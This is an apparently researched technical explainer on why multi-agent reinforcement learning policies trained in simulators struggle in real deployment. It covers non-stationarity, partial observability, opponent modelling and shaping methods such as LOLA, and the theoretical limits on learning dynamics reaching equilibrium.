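# Why learning multi-agent systems are harder to deploy in the real world than in simulation: non-stationarity, partial observability and safety

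## Learning agents, simulators and what is lost on leaving them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents improve by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings, acts on them and has a measure of how well it is doing. The agents may be robots fetching goods in a warehouse, cars at a junction, players in a video game or trading programs in a market. Researchers train most such agents in simulators, often with very good results. However, *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026), a paper on motion planning for connected vehicles, reports that policies that do well in simulation frequently struggle on real hardware, and that most studies are confined to simulation.

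Some of the difficulty is common to all robotics, because friction, sensor noise and motor wear differ between simulation and the real world. Three further difficulties grow with the number of agents. First, other agents change their behaviour, so an action that worked last month may fail today (non-stationarity). Second, each agent observes only part of the situation and usually can't observe what the others know (partial observability). Third, failures do damage, and the safety of one agent's action often depends on what another does at the same moment.

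### States, policies and returns

The state, written s, is a full description of the situation at one moment. For two robots in a corridor, it might contain their positions, their speeds and what each is carrying. At every step, each agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and the actions of all n agents form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. The reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) gives agent i a numerical reward for that step. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines a Markov game by these parts: a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the transition and reward functions, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and joint action, not on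 earlier history.

Both functions take the joint action as input, so the result of an agent's action depends on what the others do in the same step. In most versions of the model, all agents choose at the same time, without knowing the others' choices. With a single agent, the joint action is just that agent's action, and the model becomes the Markov decision process that ordinary reinforcement learning is based on.

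An agent in the field rarely receives the state itself. It receives an observation oᵢ, such as a camera image or a list of nearby obstacles, which may be incomplete or noisy. Its policy πᵢ is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed so far. (When a team shares one reward and each member has private observations, the model goes by the name Dec-POMDP, for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process.)

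The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now adds 0.729 to the return. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at any given step. A learning algorithm starts from a more or less random policy, runs it, and adjusts it so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

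The expected return of agent i, Uᵢ(π), depends on the policies of all the agents, π = (π₁, …, πₙ). This is the main difference from the single-agent case, because the best policy for agent i is defined only once the other agents' policies are specified.

### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two robots arrive from opposite sides at a doorway wide enough for one. Each can go or wait. A robot that waits gets a reward of 0, and a robot that goes while the other waits gets 1. If both go, they collide and each loses 10. In each cell below, robot A's reward comes first.

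| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Formally, Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ, where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents. "A goes, B waits" is an equilibrium because A's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it waited, and B's would fall from 0 to −10 if it went. "B goes, A waits" is an equilibrium for the same reason. "Both wait" is not, since either robot could gain 1 by going.

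There is a third equilibrium, in which both robots act at random. Suppose B goes with probability p. If A goes, its expected reward is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p, and if it waits it gets 0. The two are equal at p = 1/11, so A has no reason to prefer either action. If each robot goes with probability 1/11, neither can do better by changing alone. But this equilibrium is a poor one. Both robots wait in about 83% of meetings, one gets through in about 17%, and they collide on average once in 121 meetings. Each robot's average reward is 0, the same as if it never moved.

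The doorway has the same structure as the game of Chicken, in which two vehicles on a collision course can each go straight or swerve. Albrecht and colleagues analyse a version with different payoffs and find the same pattern of two equilibria with fixed roles and one with random choice. They also show that a shared signal can do better than independent random choice. At the doorway, this could be a traffic light that picks one robot by a fair coin. A robot with a green light would lose by waiting, and one with a red light would lose heavily by going. If both follow the light, they never collide and each averages 1/2. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It requires someone to install a light that both robots can observe and have reason to trust.

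Without the light, "A goes" and "B goes" are both equilibria, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose one over the other. Two robots from different makers could each follow an equilibrium policy and still crash, because each maker chose the equilibrium in which its own robot goes first.

### What a simulator provides

This problem hardly arises in a simulator, because one designer controls both robots. That control is one of six advantages of simulation that are wholly or partly lost in real-world deployment.

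| A simulator gives | What training does with it | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | Scores each action using information from all agents | Each agent has its own sensors, and often no one holds the whole picture |
| Steps in lockstep | All agents act at once and get the result together | Actions take unequal times and messages arrive late |
| Control of every agent's learning | The designer decides who learns, by what method and until when | Control extends only to the operator's own machines |
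| Restarts | A run begins again from any chosen state | The next attempt starts from wherever the last one ended |
| Unlimited trials | Agents practise for millions of runs | Each trial costs time, wear and staff |
| Harmless failures | Agents learn about collisions by colliding | Collisions break things and hurt people |

Moving from a simulator to a public road removes all six, while a laboratory can restore some of them. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two racing drones together in simulation and then flew them with no further training. During training, each drone's critic (a network that estimates future return and so guides the policy's updates) received the state of both drones. The policy itself used only the drone's own motion, the position of the next gates, and the opponent's position and velocity. This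 is called centralised training with decentralised execution. In the real flights, a motion-capture system of 25 cameras supplied the positions more than a hundred times a second, so the drones had better information about each other than most machines could get outdoors. The experiment also suggests that multi-agent training can help with deployment, because policies trained against an opponent transferred to the real drones more reliably than policies trained alone to follow the racing line.

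Lockstep, in which all agents finish an action before any begins the next, is easier to overlook. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) describes robot cars that were trained in a simulator that worked this way. On the floor, a car already rolling forward covered the next square in less than a second while others were still carrying out their commands. This never happened in the training simulator, so the team built a second, asynchronous simulator to look for the resulting failures before using the real cars.

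Control over the other agents' learning makes self-play possible. In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish this strict sense from a looser one, in which the agents merely use the same learning algorithm, and they use "mixed-play" for agents that learn by different algorithms. The strict version is appealing because the other agents improve along with the one being trained. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that in simulated driving, when a policy trains against itself or its earlier versions, the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy does, so nobody has to design harder exercises by hand.

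*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites a result from Gigaflow, a self-play driving simulator, of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. That figure comes from a self-play evaluation, so it measures how well the policy drives among drivers like itself and is much weaker evidence of how it would drive among unfamiliar drivers on a real street. The paper's own policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance, and it catalogues where they departed from human driving. The longer-term aim of the work is to put cars on the road in the Estonian city of Tartu.

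In self-play at the doorway, two copies of one policy that receive identical observations must go with the same probability, so the only equilibrium they can reach is the one where that probability is 1/11. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a convention that the robot on the north side goes first. Self-play may well produce such a convention, but a robot from another firm has no way of knowing it.

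In a footnote in their textbook, Albrecht and colleagues reserve the term multi-agent reinforcement learning for learning the policies of several agents together, rather than learning one policy in a system whose other members are outside the project's control. Training in a simulator is usually the first kind of problem, but it can become the second when the agents leave the simulator.

### An earlier list, written for one agent

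Engineers complained about the gap between simulators and working systems well before multi-agent systems became common. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) named nine obstacles: learning from fixed logs, learning from few samples, very large sets of states and actions, safety constraints, partial observability and non-stationarity (which they treat as one), badly specified rewards, operators who want explanations, the need to compute actions in real time, and delays. In a follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built most of these obstacles into simulated control tasks and found that two of the strongest learning algorithms of the day failed quickly even when the disturbances were mild.

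All nine obstacles, as the two papers define them, concern a single agent in a Markov decision process. Their non-stationarity comes from a pump that loses efficiency or a user whose state of mind the system cannot observe, with no other learners involved. Two of the obstacles, computing an action in time and explaining it to an operator, change little when other agents are present. The rest become harder. Logs record how the other agents used to behave, and scarce samples go out of date as those agents change. Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776. A shared reward does not show whose action earned it, and unequal delays mean the agents no longer act in step. Whether "go" is safe at the doorway depends on the other robot, so a safety rule written for one robot alone must either forbid going or rely on a guess about what the other will do.

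More recent work still starts from the single-agent frame. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a policy's results in a simulator and in the field, into mismatches of observation, action, transition and reward. It applies this scheme to agents built on large pretrained models. The scheme can include other agents as part of the transitions, but a partner's new policy then counts as a transition error that better simulated physics would not remove.

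### Three kinds of deployment

What an agent can do about such changes depends on whether it goes on learning after it leaves the simulator.

The most common choice has been to freeze the policy, so that it receives no updates once deployed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this "train-then-fix" and argue against it in *Position*. Their examples include TD-Gammon at backgammon, AlphaGo at Go and OpenAI Five at the video game Dota 2, all frozen when they competed. They argue that freezing worked in the landmark cases because the environment was stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was too short or confined for much to change.

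Other policies keep training after deployment. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, collects users' reactions to its suggestions and releases an updated policy every 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues report that it came to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders with a policy that learns online since 2021. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that pool their experience to improve one shared policy, which raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. Because these robots share a single learner, this is a much easier case than 96 robots that each learn separately.

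The third kind is in-context adaptation, in which a model with fixed weights, typically a language model, changes its behaviour in response to what it has seen in the current run. For example, it might read in its log that the other robot has given way three times, and so go through the doorway first. Formally its policy is a fixed rule from histories to actions, like AlphaGo's, but it looks like a learner to the other robot. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can in principle count as continual learning, but regard it as an open question whether a limited context leaves enough room to explore and to work out which past action earned which reward.

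They also address the objection that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively before release. They answer that conditions change and the tested policy then performs worse. With several agents, this answer applies even if no motor wears out and no user changes their mind, since the other agents may adapt whether or not this one does.

Suppose a manufacturer ships doorway robots that go with probability 1/20, slightly more cautious than the equilibrium, and tests them against each other. They collide once in 400 meetings. Then a competitor introduces a robot that learns in the field. Against such cautious partners, it earns 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average by going and nothing by waiting, so it learns to go every time. The manufacturer's robots now collide with it in one out of every 20 meetings, and their average reward in those meetings is −0.5, down from about 0.02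 against each other, even though their own software has not changed.

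## Non-stationarity: when other agents keep learning

When the competitor's robot learned to go every time, the doorway stayed the same and only that robot's policy changed. Researchers also call this kind of non-stationarity the moving-target problem.

### The definition

Agent i chooses only its own part of the joint action. The rest, a₋ᵢ, comes from the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ. What agent i experiences is therefore the true transition rule T, averaged over whatever the others currently tend to do:

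Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions. Averaging the reward function in the same way gives agent i's expected reward for aᵢ. The environment is stationary for agent i if Pᵢ and this expected reward stay fixed, and non-stationary otherwise. T never changes here, but π₋ᵢ changes whenever another agent updates its policy, and Pᵢ usually changes with it. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) derives the same average inside the equation for the long-run value of an action and identifies π₋ᵢ as its non-stationary part. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), non-stationarity is stronger when there are more agents, they know less about each other's policies and they learn by different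 algorithms. All three conditions are more common in real deployments than in simulation.

The doorway has only one state, so the definition reduces to a single number, the probability q that the other robot goes. Going is worth 1 − 11q, which is 0.45 at q = 5% and −1.2 at q = 20%. The best action switches from going to waiting at the equilibrium value of q, 1/11 or about 9%, so even a small change in the partner's behavior, from 8% to 10%, is enough to reverse it.

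Now both robots learn, each starting with a 5% probability of going. After each batch of a few thousand meetings, each robot uses the other's behaviour to work out what going would have been worth, and shifts its probability of going by a third of that amount.

| Batch | Each robot goes | Going was worth | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20% | −1.2 | Down to 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 1 | Up to 33% |
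| 4 | 33% | −2.67 | Down to 0% |

From here the robots alternate between 0% and 33% indefinitely, and in every second batch they collide in one out of nine meetings. Each robot's update, though correct for the batch it came from, is wrong for the next one because the other robot has made the same update at the same time.

Non-stationarity doesn't always produce a cycle. If the steps are a tenth as large, any small difference between the two robots grows with each update until one always goes and the other always waits, which is an equilibrium. Other games have no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) give the example of rock-paper-scissors in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If one player leans towards paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first then moves to rock, and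 they can keep switching forever. Theorists have proved that in some games, broad classes of learning rules can't settle at an equilibrium.

### Randomness, drift and strategic response

A robot that goes 5% of the time, at random, is unpredictable but stationary, so more data improves the estimate of the reward from going against it. After 10,000 attempts at the doorway, the average reward from going would usually be within 0.05 of the true value of 0.45, and it would stay there.

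Weather changes T itself, regardless of what the robots do. For example, a wet floor lengthens braking distances. If the change is slow, a learner can follow it by giving more weight to recent experience.

Other learners' changes depend on what the agent did, so they are not just drift. If robot A goes every time, a learning robot B loses 10 whenever it also goes, and learns to wait. Because A went, the value of going then rises to 1 for A. Had A always waited, B would have learned to go, and the value of going would have fallen to −10 for A. One can tell strategic response from drift by asking whether the change would still have happened if the agent had behaved differently.

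Bandit problems make this distinction precise. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each machine has fixed odds in the stochastic version, while in the adversarial version an opponent sets the payouts for every round before play begins. Performance in both is usually measured by regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing the best single machine. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that this standard definition is no longer adequate when an adaptive adversary sets payouts in response to the player's earlier choices. Different choices would have led to different payouts, so there is no fixed record to compare with.

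A frozen language model that adapts in context is a borderline case of non-stationarity. Foerster and colleagues define an enlarged state that includes the other agents' histories, and a frozen model is stationary with respect to that state. But agent i doesn't have the other agent's log of past meetings, so it faces a partner whose behaviour changes during the run for reasons it can only infer.

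### Why a moving target harms training

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The proof that the estimates converge on the true values assumes fixed transition and reward functions. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) explains that this assumption fails once other agents update their policies, so the proof no longer applies.

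The proof also requires the steps to shrink over time, which can slow the learner's response when another agent changes. A common choice is to move the estimate 1/t of the way to the new value on the t-th step, which makes it a plain average of everything seen so far. Suppose a doorway robot has made 1,000 attempts against a partner that goes 5% of the time, and has learned that going is worth 0.45. If the partner then starts going 20% of the time, the robot needs another 375 attempts before its average falls to zero, and loses 450 points on them. After 1,000 attempts against the new policy, its estimate is −0.375, which is wrong for both policies. Steps of constant size would follow the partner faster, but the estimate would keep fluctuating even if the partner stopped changing.

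Learning can still succeed without the proof. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of its environment. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that this often works in practice, provided each agent can gradually track the changes in the others.

Deep learning makes tracking harder because neural networks need a lot of data, so learners reuse old experience. A learner stores the state, action, reward and next state from each step in a replay memory, then trains its network repeatedly on random samples from it. Old records stay accurate if a single agent is learning in a fixed environment, but they can become misleading when several agents are learning. For example, the record "I went and got through" may come from a time when the partner nearly always waited, so the network trains on behaviour that the partner has since changed.

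### Correcting or relabelling old experience

Earlier researchers discarded old data, keeping only a short memory of recent experience or none at all. This wastes experience, and Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways of keeping it.

Importance weighting multiplies each record's influence by the probability of the others' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability when the record was made. Suppose the partner used to go 5% of the time and now goes 20%. A recorded collision (reward −10) gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a recorded clear passage (reward 1) gets 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. The corrected average is 0.05 × 4 × (−10) + 0.95 × 0.84 × 1 ≈ −1.2, which is the expected reward for going under the partner's new policy, although all the data came from the old one.

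A few records can get very large weights and make the estimate erratic, so the team kept the weights between 0.01 and 2. But in the doorway example, cutting the weight of 4 to 2 would change the estimate from −1.2 to −0.2.

The second method adds a "fingerprint" to each record but otherwise leaves it unchanged. The fingerprint consists of the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time, which is the share of actions that the agents choose at random. The network can then learn that the same situation has a different value early in training, when teammates make more mistakes, than it does later.

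The tests used small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, three marines against three and five against five, with a separate learning agent controlling each marine on one side. Agents without replay memory did poorly. Agents with a plain replay memory did better in every case, even though the stored experience was out of date. For networks that react only to the current observation, importance weighting helped a little and fingerprints helped much more. Recurrent networks, which retain information during a battle, gained less, and gained nothing in the smaller battle, because they could already detect from their teammates' random-looking moves that a record came from early in training.

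Importance weighting needs the other agents' exact action probabilities, both when the data was collected and when it is reused for training. A designer who trains the whole team has these probabilities, but a robot maker can't get them for a competitor's robots. Fingerprints need less information, but they work because all the agents follow one training schedule, which makes the iteration number a rough guide to everyone's skill. A competitor's updates follow a different schedule, which the robot maker can't see. The result for recurrent networks is more encouraging for real-world use, because those agents inferred their teammates' stage of learning from behaviour alone.

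### A critic with access to everyone's actions

The definition of Pᵢ averages over the other agents' actions only because agent i doesn't know what they did. Given the current state and the full joint action, T alone determines the probabilities of the next state, whatever policies produced the actions. Lowe and colleagues write this as P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π′) for any two sets of policies π and π′.

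They built a training method called MADDPG on this identity. Each agent has an actor (its policy), which uses only its own observations, and a critic, which receives all agents' observations and actions. At the doorway, robot A's critic has to learn the four values −10, 1, 0 and 0. These values stay correct however often robot B changes its habits. After training, the designer discards the critics and deploys the actors. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and the racing drones also used it.

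In tasks with more than one step, the critic doesn't completely remove non-stationarity. Its estimate includes later rewards, which depend on what the other agents do in later steps. MADDPG's update therefore uses every agent's current policy to compute the next joint action. When those policies change, the correct estimate of later rewards changes too, although what the critic has learned about each single step stays valid.

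Lowe and colleagues consider knowledge of the others' observations and policies "not a particularly restrictive assumption", since it is often available in simulation. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise assumes access to teammates' policies in the cooperative case. It adds that newer methods, which often perform better, have largely replaced MADDPG, while the centralised critic is now widely used.

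The assumption is reasonable for a team that one designer trains from start to finish, but restrictive in the field. If the robots keep learning there, their critics need live access to every other agent's observations and actions, including those of unfamiliar agents. If they stop learning, their policies remain fitted to the partners they trained with. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that these methods typically assume a fixed set of agents and full observability during training, and often struggle when either changes at deployment.

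### Freezing some agents while others learn

If no other agent updates, π₋ᵢ is constant and agent i faces a single-agent problem, for which the convergence proofs hold. In the doorway example, if robot B is frozen at 5% while A learns, A learns to go every time, as the competitor's robot did. If A is then frozen while B learns, B learns to wait, because B now loses 10 by going. When A learns again, it has no reason to change, so the two have reached an equilibrium without the cycle that simultaneous learning produced. The teams of craft robots described earlier were also trained in alternation.

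Freezing makes each phase stationary, but it doesn't guarantee that the phases converge. In rock-paper-scissors, alternating best responses still cycle, only more slowly. A common safeguard in self-play, which Papoudakis and colleagues describe, is to draw the opponent at random from the current policy and stored earlier versions, so that a policy gains little by beating only the latest one.

The Chinese AI company Moonshot used freezing on a large scale for its language model Kimi K2.5. The model can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and hands them to subagents that work in parallel. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, states that Moonshot trained only the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The subagents ran on fixed copies of the model saved at intermediate stages, and the training procedure treated their answers as observations, much like the results of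 a web search. Moonshot says that training the orchestrator and subagents together is unstable, and that the final result is weak evidence of how well each subagent worked. Some subagents may do bad work even when the final answer is correct, or good work when it is wrong.

Even with frozen subagents, the orchestrator needed extra reward terms to learn to delegate. Its reward was r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf, where r_perf measures success at the task. The first term rewards creating subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to fall back on doing everything itself. The second rewards subtasks that subagents complete, which stops the orchestrator from collecting the first reward by launching subagents that do nothing useful. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on task success.

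On broad search tasks, the resulting system raised item-level F1, an accuracy score that combines precision and completeness, from 72.8% with a single agent to 79.0%, and worked up to 4.5 times faster. These results don't show how a team with frozen subagents compares with one in which every agent learns, so the case for freezing still rests on Moonshot's reasons and on how smoothly training went. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other public industrial case that explicitly disclosed reinforcement learning of an orchestrator, and judged that outsiders couldn't reproduce this one in full.

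*Kimi K2.5* describes the feedback from subagents as "non-stationary". By the definition above, a frozen subagent that gives different answers to the same request is random but still stationary. The feedback was non-stationary only in that Moonshot deliberately switched from small subagents to larger ones during training.

Moonshot could freeze the subagents because it owns them, but an operator cannot stop anyone else's agents from learning. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted that companies would train models to coordinate instead of writing each subagent's role by hand. It also predicted that matters would become vastly more complicated once agents from different companies, with competing interests, had to deal with each other.

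### Modelling the other agent

An agent can model another agent from its observed actions, even if it can't control it or inspect its policy. In opponent modelling (the term also covers partners), an agent fits an approximate policy π̂ⱼ to the actions of agent j and uses it in place of the real one. Lowe and colleagues do this by maximum likelihood, choosing the model under which the observed actions are most probable. They refit the model to the latest data before every update of the critic.

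It is hard to choose how many past meetings the robot should use to estimate its partner's behavior. From twenty observed meetings at the doorway, it can estimate a 5% rate only to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error), so it can't tell whether its partner's rate is above or below 9%. A hundred meetings reduce the error to about 2 points, but only if the partner stayed the same throughout. If the partner changes every 50 meetings, any window long enough for an accurate estimate will include outdated behavior.

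Some methods need less data because they assume more about the other agent. Papoudakis and colleagues describe work by Raileanu and colleagues in which an agent infers another's goal by running its own policy network with the roles swapped. It adjusts its guess about the goal until the network's output matches what the other agent did. This saves data if the two agents have similar policies, but with a robot from another manufacturer it could produce a confident wrong guess.

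Fitting a model of another agent's policy also requires data on both its actions and the observations it was responding to. In simulation, both are in the log. On a factory floor, a robot may see another machine brake without knowing which obstacle the other machine's sensors detected.

The other agent may be building a model too. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort ways to handle non-stationarity into five levels: ignoring it, forgetting old data, preparing for certain types of opponent, learning a model of the opponent, and "theory of mind", where an agent allows for the other's reasoning about it. At the fourth level, the model describes what the other agent does now, but not how it will change in response.

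### Shaping what the other agent learns

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) includes the other agent's learning response in the calculation. Its method, LOLA, starts from a "naive" learner. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, such as their network weights, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the agents' expected returns. If agent 1 is naive, it changes θ₁ by a step of size δ in the direction that most increases V₁, as though θ₂ were fixed.

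A LOLA agent assumes that agent 2 is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the assumed step size. It then evaluates its own return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), and improves this quantity instead. To a first approximation, the update is:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first two terms are the naive learning update. The last term is the product of how much a change in agent 2's policy affects agent 1 and how much agent 1 can redirect agent 2's learning by changing its own policy.

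Suppose robot A goes through the doorway with probability p and robot B with probability q, so that V_A = p(1 − 11q) and V_B = q(1 − 11p). When both probabilities are 20%, A's naive gradient is −1.2, so a naive A would go less often. The LOLA term is (−11p) × (−11) × η = 121pη. With η = 0.1, this adds 2.42 and brings the total to 1.22. A therefore goes more often, because doing so will teach B to wait. Against a naive B, A ends up going every time.

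The standard test for such methods is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better in any single round, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, a pair can sustain cooperation by playing tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move.

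In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners nearly always ended in mutual defection, with an average reward of −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. They played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. When a LOLA learner played against a naive one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

These figures come from agents that could calculate all gradients exactly and read each other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried a harder task, the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains a point for any coin it collects and loses two when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate those parameters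 from behaviour, as they would in the real world, the figure fell to about 60% and training became less stable.

LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. In *COLA* (2022), Willi and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. At the doorway, two identical LOLA robots that both start at 20%, with η = 0.1, each calculate that going more often will teach the other to wait, so both go more often. This repeats at every later step until both always go and collide at every meeting.

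Later methods fix some of LOLA's problems. COLA looks for updates that are consistent with each other when both agents look ahead. Stable Opponent Shaping has convergence guarantees because it combines LOLA with an older rule that anticipates the other agent's step without trying to influence it. Meulemans and colleagues, in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), found that LOLA leads to cooperation when agents look only a few learning steps ahead. When they look many steps ahead, each agent tries to extort the other, and cooperation breaks down. An agent extorts another by keeping the larger share for itself while ensuring that the other's best option is to give in.

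### Cooperation without an assumed learning rule

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption about how the other agent learns. They trained agents to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player got −1. The agents were small recurrent networks that received the whole history of the game. Their weights changed only between games, but within a game they could respond to what the other player had done so far.

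The training relied mainly on varied opponents. Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against simple fixed players, without being told which kind it was facing. Each fixed player was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The team tried two training methods. The first was a standard actor-critic algorithm (A2C), in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, then uses these predictions to look 15 rounds ahead and favour actions with higher returns.

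With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed players, and also when the researchers kept the fixed players but revealed the opponent's identity at the start of each game. Both results suggest that cooperation depended on the agents having to work out during the game whom they were playing.

To find out why, the team trained agents in separate stages. First they trained an agent only against fixed players, and it learned to identify each one and switch to the best response within a game. Then they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, exploiting the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. Finally they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within games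 and then, through the weight updates, from one game to the next. In the mixed pool these stages happen together, because the fixed players keep the agents adaptive, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners.

This removes LOLA's two most unrealistic requirements, because no agent reads another's parameters or assumes that the other follows a particular learning rule. So far, the evidence comes from only one game, with two players, two actions and small networks. In the last step of the analysis, some pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues see their result as a scalable path for large pretrained models, which also adapt in context and have trained on varied behaviour, but they did not test one.

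Their second step matters most for deployed policies that are frozen. An agent that adapted within each game, but whose weights no longer changed, lost out to an opponent that kept training against it. A company's frozen language model, deployed to negotiate or trade, is in a similar position if a competitor can practise against it for long enough. Training the model in a mixed pool beforehand might protect it, but showing this would require another experiment, in which a new opponent trains specifically to exploit the cooperative agents after their weights have been frozen.

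## What can and cannot be guaranteed when everyone learns

Each experiment so far covers one game and a few learning rules. A theorem can cover every game, or every learning rule of a given kind, but it applies only when its assumptions hold. The theorems below are mostly about games with a single state, like the doorway, where a policy is a probability for each action.

### Two learners that circle

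In matching pennies, two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match and loses 1 to B if they differ. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In its only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. Let x be the probability that A shows heads minus the probability that A shows tails, and let y be the same for B. A's expected payoff is then xy, B's is −xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0.

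Suppose each player continuously adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own payoff. A then changes x at the rate y, and B changes y at the rate −x. The players circle the equilibrium at a fixed distance, because the rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2xy = 0. If they instead move in separate steps of size η, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², and they spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows tenfold in about 460 steps.

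The extra-gradient method fixes this with a small change to the rule. Each player works out where one ordinary step would take them both, then moves from its original position using the payoffs at that trial point. Each step now multiplies x² + y² by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any η below 1, so the players spiral inwards. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists this among several methods that provably converge in zero-sum games. Such results encouraged hope that some simple rule would reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

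### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, had already shown this to be impossible for a broad class of learning rules, called uncoupled, in which each player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on how everyone is playing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Robots whose competing makers keep their reward functions private would normally learn this way. LOLA is not uncoupled, because its update uses the other agent's return.

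Their theorem assumes that every player sees the exact probabilities in everyone's current policy, which is more than a real robot would know. The other premises are more restrictive. Play changes continuously, with no randomness and no memory of earlier play. Each player's rate of change is a smooth function of the current policies x and its own payoffs uᵢ, written ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ). Small displacements from the equilibrium must also die away exponentially. The players needn't be rational or try to raise their payoffs. Under these premises, no uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium.

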